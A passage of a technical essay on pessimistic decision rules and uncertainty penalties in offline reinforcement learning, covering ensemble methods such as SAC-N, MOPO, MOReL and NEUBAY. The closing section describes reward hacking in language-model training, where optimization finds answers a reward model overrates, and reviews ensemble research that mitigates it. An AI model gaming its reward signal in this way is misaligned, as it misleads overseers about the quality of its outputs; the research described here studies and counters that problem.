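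The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each but have unreliable labels, the highest of which reads 60. A greedy chooser takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

This supports the pessimistic rule as a correction for estimation error, because the rule penalizes uncertain estimates more than reliable ones.

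### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction: start with a prior for the options' true values, update it on the estimates, and rank the options by their posterior means. If the prior is right, each posterior mean is the option's expected true value given all the data. The agent chooses using those same data, so picking the highest posterior mean adds no bias.

For the backup tools, suppose the prior for each true mean is a normal distribution centered at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. This has the same effect as adding 25 imaginary trials with an average of 0.5. A's posterior mean is

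(25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.6) / 125 = 0.58,

and B's, by the same calculation, is 0.53. The Bayesian therefore agrees with the pessimist, but other priors change the answer:

| Prior for each tool | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered at 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.53 | A |
| Centered at 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |
| Centered at 0.8, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.79 | B |

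In the last row, the prior raises the estimate for B. If most backup tools are good, four mediocre trials are weak evidence that this one isn't. A lower confidence bound can only lower an estimate, and it does so most for the options with the fewest trials, even when there is good reason to expect them to do well.

Ranking by posterior means is the averaging rule from the first section. The optimizer's curse is therefore an argument against using raw estimates without correction, and an agent that averages with a good prior has already made that correction.

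A good prior is hard to get. With many similar options, an analyst can estimate one from how widely their results vary. Hierarchical models do this, and both Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 paper by Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu use them. Such methods may still work when there is some error in their assumptions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong. But an analyst with only two backup tools to compare can learn very little from them about backup tools in general.

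### What a pessimist can guarantee

Without a prior, we can still ask for a guarantee that holds whatever the true means are. Let μ be an option's true mean and μ̂ its average in the log, and suppose every true mean is inside its range. Use c for the option the pessimist chooses and * for the best option. Then

$$\mu_* - \mu_c \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_c - b_c) \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_* - b_*) \;\le\; 2b_*.$$

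The first step holds because the chosen option's true mean is at least its lower limit. The second holds because the pessimist chose the option with the highest lower limit, so the best option's lower limit can't be higher. The third holds because the best option's average is at most b<sub>*</sub> below its true mean, and its lower limit is b<sub>*</sub> below that average.

So the pessimist's regret is at most twice the uncertainty about the best option. If A is the better tool, the regret is at most 0.49. If B is better, the bound is 2.45, which is useless because the true means can differ by at most 1.

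By similar reasoning, the greedy rule's regret is at most b<sub>*</sub> + b<sub>c</sub>, and the optimist's is at most 2b<sub>c</sub>. Both bounds depend on the uncertainty about the option the rule chooses, which may have hardly any trials in a fixed log.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the greedy rule does badly. The best option always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the log has 980 trials of the best option and one trial of each of 20 others. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 gave 1 on its only trial. The greedy rule then picks one that did, while a pessimist picks the best option.

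In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) argue that overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. One large overestimate of any option can be enough to cause a bad choice, while underestimates do little damage as long as one good option has a reasonably accurate estimate. They also argue that most real tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to evaluate most of them, so a greedy method will probably overestimate some bad policy and pick it.

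They also consider partial pessimism, which subtracts only a fraction λ of the uncertainty. If u is the uncertainty about some good policy and U is the largest uncertainty about any policy, their bound on regret includes the terms

$$(1+\lambda)\,u + (1-\lambda)\,U.$$

At λ = 1 the second term disappears. The bound is also lowest there, because U is at least as large as u. But Buckman and colleagues say that the best λ is generally between 0 and 1, so the amount of pessimism with the best guarantee may not work best.

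### Data about one good policy

In the backup example, the pessimist's guarantee requires plenty of data about the best option but doesn't require any about the others. The general condition is single-policy coverage, which requires the log to contain the situations and actions that one good policy would lead to. All-policy coverage requires the same for every policy the agent might choose. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat the distinction as one of the field's key concepts.

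Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number C*. When there is only one choice to make, C* can be taken as 1 divided by the best option's share of the logged trials. With N trials, the pessimist's expected regret is at most about √(C*/N), apart from constants and logarithms. If the best option supplies a tenth of 10,000 trials, C* is 10 and √(C*/N) is about 0.03.

Even with good coverage, the pessimistic rule may not do best. If the best option makes up more than half of the log, the agent can pick the most frequent option and ignore the scores. When the best option's share is two thirds, the expected regret of this method is below 0.003 after 100 trials, and it falls exponentially as the log grows. But the method fails if the people who created the log mostly chose badly. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty makes the pessimistic rule optimal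 in both situations.

With a very large penalty, the pessimistic rule becomes equivalent to this method. The option with the most trials then has the highest lower limit regardless of its average, so the rule picks whatever people did most often.

### Choices with several steps

An agent often has to choose a sequence of actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the pessimistic rule to this case with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backward. For each state s and action a at step h, it calculates

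$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated value of the next state. The penalty Γ is large where the log has little relevant data. The algorithm also limits values to the possible range. In each state, the agent plans to take the action with the highest Q̂, and that Q̂ is the state's value V̂.

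Suppose the agent can either leave some data on an old disk or copy it to a new one. Leaving it has an estimated total reward of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.02. Copying earns no reward in itself, but the agent can then use one of two tools. The first tool has an estimated reward of 0.90, but its penalty is 0.70 because the log has few records of it. The second has an estimated reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.05.

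Working backward, the agent scores the tools at 0.20 and 0.55 and plans to use the second. If copying the data also has a penalty of 0.02, copying scores 0.53, compared with 0.48 for leaving the data where it is, so the agent copies the data and uses the second tool.

Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors at every step, the regret is at most

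$$2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy π* leads to. If copying and using the second tool is the best policy, the bound is 2 × (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.14. The penalty of 0.70 doesn't count, because the best policy never uses the first tool. If the first tool is in fact better, the bound is 1.44.

The agent can do better than the people who created the log, since it can combine good steps from different attempts. Jin and colleagues show how to calculate large enough penalties when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. With neural networks, penalties usually aren't guaranteed to be large enough, and developers often base them on disagreement within an ensemble, as the next section describes.

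The theorem doesn't assume that the log covers everything, but it does assume that the log comes from the environment in which the agent will act. If the log contains nothing about the best policy, C* is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that no method can then consistently improve on existing behavior without further assumptions. Steier recommends against deploying a new policy when coverage is poor, and lists offline learning with misspecified models among the problems that researchers don't yet understand well.

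### When all three rules are optimal

Xiao and colleagues question whether such theorems show that pessimism is better than other rules. They fix the number of trials of each option and consider each rule's worst-case expected regret, which is its expected regret under the least favorable true means. No rule can keep this below a constant divided by √n<sub>min</sub>, where n<sub>min</sub> is the number of trials of the least-tried option. The lowest achievable worst case is called the minimax rate.

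The pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all reach this rate up to a logarithmic factor, as does any rule in between. Their shared upper bound is

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

with a particular choice of δ. (The constant is large. For two options, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the least-tried option has about 54,000 trials.)

The rules tie because a pessimist does badly if the least-tried option is the best, and an optimist does badly if it is the worst. By this standard, the log for tools A and B gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

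In a second result, Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every problem, so we can't pick a winner by that standard either. For any rule, there are problems on which some other rule with a respectable worst case has a regret many times smaller, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate.

The proof compares two problems that differ only in which option is better. Suppose each option has 100 trials, and the true means are 1 for option 1 and 0 for option 2. A rule that picks option 1 unless option 2's average is at least 0.1 higher has about 1/200 of the greedy rule's regret. If the true means are swapped, that rule has more regret than the greedy rule.

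In the first problem, though, the greedy rule's regret is less than a trillionth. The theorem is about ratios, and a huge ratio between two negligible numbers shouldn't worry a designer. Xiao and colleagues' simulations are better evidence that the choice of rule matters. With 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when the log was mostly trials of the best or tenth-best option, and the optimistic rule did best when the log had very few trials of the good options and many of the others.

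### How often pessimism wins

Since each rule wins on some problems, it matters which problems are more common. Xiao and colleagues consider logs with unlimited data on m of the k options and one trial of each of the rest. As a prior, they assume that every set of m options is equally likely to be the well-tested one. The probability that the pessimist has a lower bound on regret than the optimist is then at least

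$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This is 50% for two options with one well tested, and 99.6% for ten options with five well tested. The pessimist needs only one good option among the well-tested ones, whereas the optimist needs data on the bad options to avoid them.

This result compares upper bounds, which may differ from the actual regrets. Xiao and colleagues therefore also simulated up to 10,000 problems for each number of options. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best quickly approached 1.

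The prior assumes that people chose at random which options to test. When people avoid actions they consider dangerous, their judgment is usually better than chance, which strengthens the case for pessimism about actions missing from the log. The case is weaker if those actions are missing because of an old habit or a guardrail that blocked good actions by mistake.

### What the favorable criterion assumes

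Xiao and colleagues give a criterion that favors pessimism. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by that problem's difficulty, and judge the rule by its largest ratio across problems. A problem's difficulty is the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best option's value if that option were identified in advance. By this criterion, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do worse by an unlimited factor.

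For the backup tools, the typical error in estimating the best value is about 0.08 if A is best and 0.40 if B is best. The same regret therefore counts five times as much when A, the well-tested tool, is best. The criterion penalizes a rule more for missing a good option with plenty of data than for missing a good option that hardly anyone has tried.

This comes close to assuming the pessimist's priorities. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the result as only a characterization of pessimism. The optimality results of Jin and colleagues rely on a similar weighting, because they measure regret relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

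The weighting is reasonable for a designer who wants an agent to use existing evidence well and doesn't blame it for missing opportunities that the evidence couldn't reveal. It is less suitable when missed opportunities matter in themselves. If a health service passes over an excellent treatment that has been tried only four times, the failure counts as small under the criterion, but patients lose as much as they would if the treatment had been tried a thousand times.

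## Ensembles in offline reinforcement learning

In the backup example, the agent could judge its uncertainty by counting how often it had tried each tool. Counting doesn't help when situations almost never repeat exactly, as with the joint angles of a robot. In such cases, developers usually train an ensemble, which is several neural networks with the same task and data but different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks to agree about situations in the log but doesn't push them to agree about other situations, so their disagreement can serve as a rough measure of uncertainty.

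Some agents use an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state and reward. Others use an ensemble of value networks that each directly estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state.

Most of the experiments below use D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated tasks such as making a robot hop or run. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. Newer agents have exceeded the scores from 2020 to 2022, which are useful mainly for comparisons within each study.

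### A penalty on uncertain predictions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an agent inside a learned model and subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of how wrong the model may be for that state and action, and λ is the penalty coefficient.

Suppose an agent compares two plans of two steps each. Plan A has a predicted reward of 1 per step, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.6. Plan B has a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.02 at each step. With λ = 1, A scores 1.3 and B scores 1.36, so the agent chooses B. With λ = 0.5, A scores 1.65 and B scores 1.38, so it chooses A.

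Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its true return, provided that u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and λ is large enough. An error in predicting one step can put the agent in a state with a very different future, so λ must account for all the reward at stake later. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99. An uncertainty of 0.01 then results in a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

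The practical version doesn't have this guarantee. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues leave λ to the user, who should raise it if u understates the error.

This u is small when the networks confidently predict different next states, even though at least one of them is badly wrong. It is also large when they all correctly predict that the outcome is highly random, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. The original penalty can therefore reflect risk but not ambiguity. Later versions typically use disagreement between the networks, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes one such version that trains controllers for real robots.

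On 12 D4RL datasets, the penalty raised the average score from about 24 to 37 compared with a similar agent without it. It helped on 11 of them, but on the other, a dataset for the hopping robot, the score fell from 56 to 24. An agent that imitated the actions in that dataset scored 112.

The penalized agent could still outperform the behavior in its data. Yu and colleagues gave it records of a simulated robot running and rewarded it for jumping. Its average return was about 4,000, while the best run in the records would have earned about 1,800 under the same reward.

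### A halt state for unknown territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) classifies each combination of state and action as known or unknown. The agent trains four models to predict the next state and finds the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance is below a threshold, the combination counts as known and carries no penalty. Otherwise, the simulation sends the agent to a halt state that it can never leave, and it receives a large negative reward at every later step.

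Suppose the uncertainties of the two plans above are distances of this kind. With a threshold of 0.5, plan A leads to the halt state at its second step, so the agent chooses B. With a threshold of 0.7, both plans count as fully known, and the agent chooses A, which scores 2 to B's 1.4. A small change in the threshold can therefore turn a step that leads to the halt state into one with no penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty has an advantage because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

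MOReL's halt state resembles the twin model in Cohen and Hutter's proof, since both treat an unknown future as a disaster. But Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps the twin model because the evidence can't rule it out, while MOReL includes the disaster by design.

Kidambi and colleagues also tested an agent without the halt state. It learned well at first, but its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, apparently because it had begun to exploit errors in its model. With the halt state, learning was much steadier, and a policy's value in the pessimistic simulation never substantially exceeded its value in the real task.

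That is good evidence of protection against the optimizer's curse in these tasks. It doesn't show that the detector finds every unknown situation, because four networks can agree and still be wrong.

### The lowest of several value estimates

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, did without a model of the environment. Their agent, SAC-N, trains N value networks Q<sub>1</sub>, …, Q<sub>N</sub> by repeating these steps:

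1. Take a recorded step from the log, consisting of a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′.
2. Let the current policy propose an action a′ in s′, and find the lowest of the N estimates of its value.
3. Train every network to predict a target for the original action, equal to the reward plus the discounted lowest estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j} Q_j(s',a').$$

4. Adjust the policy toward actions whose lowest estimate is high.

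(The full algorithm also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.)

Taking the lowest of the networks' estimates counteracts overestimates that training on a fixed log can't correct, because the networks usually disagree more about unfamiliar actions. An and colleagues found that this lowered the estimates for random actions much more than for actions like those in the data.

The method averaged 16 across 18 D4RL datasets with two networks and 84.5 with larger ensembles. The two-network version did slightly better on two of the datasets, both for a running robot.

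Value networks can also give similar estimates without data to support them. Suppose a robot's log contains only low motor speeds, and every network's estimate happens to rise with speed at the same rate. The estimates will then be similar even at speeds far above any in the log, and taking the minimum will barely lower the estimate. An and colleagues found that performance on one hopping dataset was worse when the slopes of the networks' estimates were more closely aligned.

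A second agent, EDAC, therefore adds a training term that pushes the networks' slopes apart. It averaged 85.2 and needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopping tasks, where SAC-N had needed 200 to 500. But part of the disagreement among EDAC's networks now comes from this term rather than from gaps in the data. The designer chooses the term's strength, and that choice affects how pessimistic the agent is.

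An earlier agent, BCQ, used a milder rule. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), its value targets mix the lower and the higher of two networks' estimates, with a fixed weight w on the lower:

$$w \min(Q_1,Q_2) + (1-w)\max(Q_1,Q_2).$$

If w is 0.75 and the estimates are 0.4 and 0.8, the result is 0.5. BCQ also makes the agent more cautious by limiting which actions it can take. A separate network proposes actions that resemble those in the data, and the agent chooses only among small variations on these proposals.

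### Ensemble size as a pessimism setting

SAC-N has no explicit penalty coefficient, but N does the same job. If the networks' estimates behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, An and colleagues give an approximation for the expected minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma.$$

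Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and π is the usual constant. Some values are:

| Number of networks | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 3.0 |

Suppose the estimates for a familiar action have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and those for an unfamiliar one have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08. With 5 networks, the expected minimums are about 0.58 and 0.60, which favors the unfamiliar action. With 100, they are about 0.55 and 0.50, which favors the familiar one. The preference switches at about 13 networks, even though the data are the same.

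People often add networks to an ensemble to measure uncertainty more accurately. That is the main effect of a larger ensemble if the agent averages the estimates or subtracts a fixed number of standard deviations. If the agent takes the minimum, a larger ensemble also makes it more cautious. A team that moves from 5 networks to 100 roughly doubles the penalty for uncertainty, perhaps without meaning to.

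In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) make this setting explicit. Their agent draws N models and uses only the k that give an action the lowest values. They prove that its value estimates never fall as k increases and, on average, never rise as N increases. On one dataset for a running robot, the agent scored 113.9 with N = 5 and k = 5, and 106.4 when N rose to 12 and k stayed at 5. With N = 10, raising k from 4 to 8 improved the score from 95.5 to 111.2.

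### Shared targets can undo the pessimism

In SAC-N, all the networks learn from the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this common practice can make value estimates too *high*. They compared it with an ensemble in which each network learns from its own estimate of the next action's value and the agent applies its penalty only after combining the networks' estimates.

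The problem comes from the way networks generalize. Lowering the estimate for one action can raise the estimate for another, much as pushing down one end of a seesaw raises the other end. Suppose that for every 1 the estimate for action B falls, the estimate for action A rises by 0.5. The uncertainty is 0.1 at A and 0.4 at B. With shared targets, the penalty at B feeds through to A, and the total penalty at A is

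0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1.

Subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate, so the agent becomes optimistic about A. With separate targets, errors pass between A and B within each network before the agent measures the spread. If the errors are independent, the spread at A is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. A spread can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version of this for extremely wide networks. They also ran 1,000 simulations with simple linear models. Even after they excluded the runs in which learning might diverge, 221 produced a negative penalty somewhere.

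The difference was largest in AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. With separate targets, the agent scored over 70 on the two large-maze datasets. Two versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed from the separate-target version by only two lines.

On easier tasks, the shared minimum matched separate targets with 4 networks, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues' agent also shares its targets, yet it needed hundreds of networks on the hopping tasks. Shared targets therefore don't always cause failure, and a value of N that works well for one algorithm may work badly for another.

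Even with separate targets, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes needed an additional penalty on actions outside the data, particularly when the data came only from experts. They suggest that an ensemble can't make accurate predictions about bad actions if its training data contains none. The log of a carefully run server would have the same gap, because it contains few examples of the harmful actions that a guardrail most needs to detect.

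### How the methods match the decision rules

The pessimistic methods differ substantially only when there are more than two networks. With two, any mixture that gives the lower estimate at least half the weight is equivalent to a penalty on disagreement. For example, estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The minimum is the average minus one standard deviation, and BCQ's mixture with w = 0.75 is the average minus half a standard deviation.

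| Method | Closest decision rule | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum over an ensemble (SAC-N, EDAC) | Maxmin | The networks are repeated training runs, not a set of all plausible models, and the worst network can change at every step |
| Fixed mixture of minimum and maximum (BCQ) | Alpha-maxmin | The two extremes may reflect accidents of training, and BCQ also restricts the available actions |
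| Penalty on disagreement (later versions of MOPO) | Smooth ambiguity, approximately | The penalty may cover disagreements that don't affect the reward, and a large one can reject an action that is at least as good under every model |
| Plain average | Ambiguity neutrality | Equal weights for the networks may differ from the posterior weights, and the average keeps any error that all the networks share |

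The first match is weaker than it looks because SAC-N takes a new minimum at every step. This reintroduces the rectangular sets discussed earlier, so SAC-N's estimate may combine bad outcomes that no single network predicts together.

The ensemble also differs from a guardrail's plausible set because it contains whatever networks the training runs happened to produce. If all 100 networks overestimate the value of a dangerous action, their minimum is also too high, and SAC-N gives no bound on the true probability of harm.

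The match with smooth ambiguity depends on the earlier approximation for small θ, which subtracts a penalty for variance in expected utility across models. A MOPO-style penalty usually measures disagreement about the next state instead. If the models disagree only about the color of a status light that doesn't affect utility, the smooth rule subtracts nothing, but a MOPO-style penalty may still apply.

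Large penalties can also make an agent reject an action that is no worse than the alternative on any estimate and may be much better. Suppose one action is worth 0 according to both of two networks, and another is worth 0 according to one and 10 according to the other. The second action has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so an agent that subtracts four standard deviations scores it at −15 and chooses the first. Neither maxmin nor the exact smooth rule would rank the first action higher.

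Ghasemipour and colleagues used such coefficients in their maze experiments, subtracting four or eight standard deviations. With 64 normally distributed estimates, the lowest is typically about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, so their agent is usually more pessimistic than one that uses the lowest estimate.

Lin and colleagues' agent comes closer to the smooth rule. It weights each of the k models it keeps in proportion to e<sup>−θq</sup>, where q is the model's estimate of the action's future value. When the models are equally likely, the exponential smooth rule uses the same adjusted weights for small changes in a plan. But the agent first discards the more favorable models and chooses new weights for each state and action.

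### NEUBAY and the case for averaging

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether offline agents need this kind of pessimism. Their agent, NEUBAY, maximizes its average return over an ensemble of models. They call this "ambiguity-neutrality" and connect it to Ellsberg's work.

The first example is a two-armed bandit whose first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, so the ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as large for the second. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent chooses the first arm on all 100 pulls, whatever reward the second arm gives. Without a penalty, it learns to try the second arm for a while and then settle on the better arm.

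For example, suppose an agent tries the second arm ten times and then always chooses the better arm. If the second arm gives a reward 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46 on average, compared with 50 for the pessimist. If the second arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent earns about 90, while the pessimist still earns 50.

The averaging agent does well here because it can learn after training ends, which the theory in the previous section didn't allow for. The bandit is also safe to explore, since a bad pull loses at most one reward. If pulling the second arm could wipe a company's only backup, trying it ten times would be unsafe.

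For harder tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 models. It picks one at random for each simulated run and uses it throughout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to tell from experience which kind of environment it is in. After training, the agent has a strategy for finding out what works, as the averaging agent does in the bandit.

Without a penalty, the agent needs another defense against overestimated values, and Ni and colleagues use long simulations. When a simulated run stops, a value network estimates the remaining reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only about 0.007 after 500, so its errors matter much less. Errors in the simulated steps can still build up, so NEUBAY stops a run once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

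NEUBAY therefore still uses disagreement, but as a rule for stopping simulations instead of as a penalty. MOReL also stops a simulation at an unknown step, but it then treats the outcome as a disaster, while NEUBAY uses its value network's estimate of future reward. When Ni and colleagues made simulations stop earlier, by lowering the disagreement limit so that 10% of the dataset exceeded it, NEUBAY's average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent severely overestimated its future reward.

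The best competing method on those 12 datasets, which is a pessimistic one, averaged 83.6. Lin and colleagues' agent averages 81.7 on the same datasets, so averaging and pessimism are close on this benchmark. The kind of data makes more difference. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets from D4RL and a second benchmark, NeoRL, into three groups:

| Type of dataset | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|
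| Low-quality behavior | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

This fits the bandit example fairly well. An agent has more to gain from trying something new when the recorded behavior is poor. When the data cover only a narrow range of behavior, the models have little information about anything outside that range, and averaging their predictions doesn't remove their errors there.

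### Putting the penalty back

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty on disagreement to NEUBAY and left everything else the same. In the table below, a coefficient of 1 means the agent subtracts 1 from the predicted reward when disagreement is at its average level for the dataset. The AntMaze column covers the four tasks on which the agent made any progress.

| Penalty coefficient | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze |
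|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

Some scores improved much more than the averages. On the hopping robot's medium dataset, which has narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. It also raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2 on the hopping robot's dataset of random behavior, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen. Each of these improvements needed a different penalty coefficient. Heavy penalties made the agent significantly worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets.

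This is a better test of pessimism than comparing NEUBAY with MOPO, because those two differ in many other ways. It gives little support to always applying a penalty or always averaging. But Ni and colleagues designed the rest of NEUBAY to work without a penalty, so an agent built around pessimism might benefit more from one.

### Average return and harm

Ni and colleagues suggest that designers could restore penalties in safety-critical settings. This is sensible, but benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a penalty prevents harm.

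Jiang and Xie describe offline learning as a way to avoid the danger of experimenting on patients, students and other people. Yet they define a policy's value as its expected discounted return, as researchers in the field usually do, and D4RL scores are also averages. Suppose one robot controller scores 90 in 99 out of 100 runs, but wrecks the robot and scores 0 in the other. Its average is 89.1, so it ranks above a controller that always scores 85.

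Giving the wreck a large negative reward would help only if it occurs during testing. For each locomotion dataset in D4RL, Ni and colleagues trained six agents and tested each for 20 episodes. If a disaster had a 0.1% chance of occurring in each episode, there would be an 89% chance that none of the 120 episodes contained one.

The average can also hide differences between training runs. On one medium dataset for a walking robot, NEUBAY had the highest average score, 106.4, with a standard deviation of 23 across its six runs. Another method averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A designer with only one robot and one training run might reasonably prefer the second method.

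Pessimism about models also differs from caution about outcomes. If every network predicts that an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a penalty on disagreement doesn't lower the action's score. The agent will avoid the action only if the reward function penalizes the disaster heavily enough. If the reward function omits the harm, even perfect predictions of it won't change the agent's choice.

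The penalty is easier to transfer to safety than the usual way of choosing it. Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running trained agents in the true environment, which is common practice on these benchmarks. A designer who tuned a harm penalty this way would have to let insufficiently cautious agents act in the real world to find out which settings were too low.

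## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

In the control tasks of the previous section, a simulator supplied the rewards, and some agents used the lowest of an ensemble's predictions of future reward. Nobody can write a formula for how good a language model's answer is, so developers usually have to train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score answers.

### How a reward model goes wrong

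People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and training adjusts the scores so that this formula fits the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%.

Developers use reward-model scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it tends to write higher-scoring answers.

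Both methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates. Score and quality usually rise together at first, but with more optimization the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a problem of decision-making under model misspecification. A reward model can predict people's choices well for ordinary answers and still be unreliable for the repetitive or overlong ones that optimization finds.

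### Five reward models instead of one

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a way to study this without paying people to judge every answer. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In October 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same approach to test ensembles:

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 prompts.
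2. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, chose the better answer. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the choices, because human raters disagree about that often.
3. Five small reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, learned from these choices. They differed only in their random seeds for fine-tuning.
4. The language model optimized the combined score of the five, while the gold model measured the true quality of its answers.

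They combined the scores r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>k</sub> in three ways:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted} = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance}.$$

For example, suppose three reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
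| Short and correct | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Off topic | 2.0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

One model badly overrates the off-topic answer, which is enough to give it the higher average. The other two rules choose the correct answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. This formula has the same form as the certainty equivalent in the exponential smooth ambiguity rule, with the variance penalty's λ corresponding to θ/2.

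In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the original language model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

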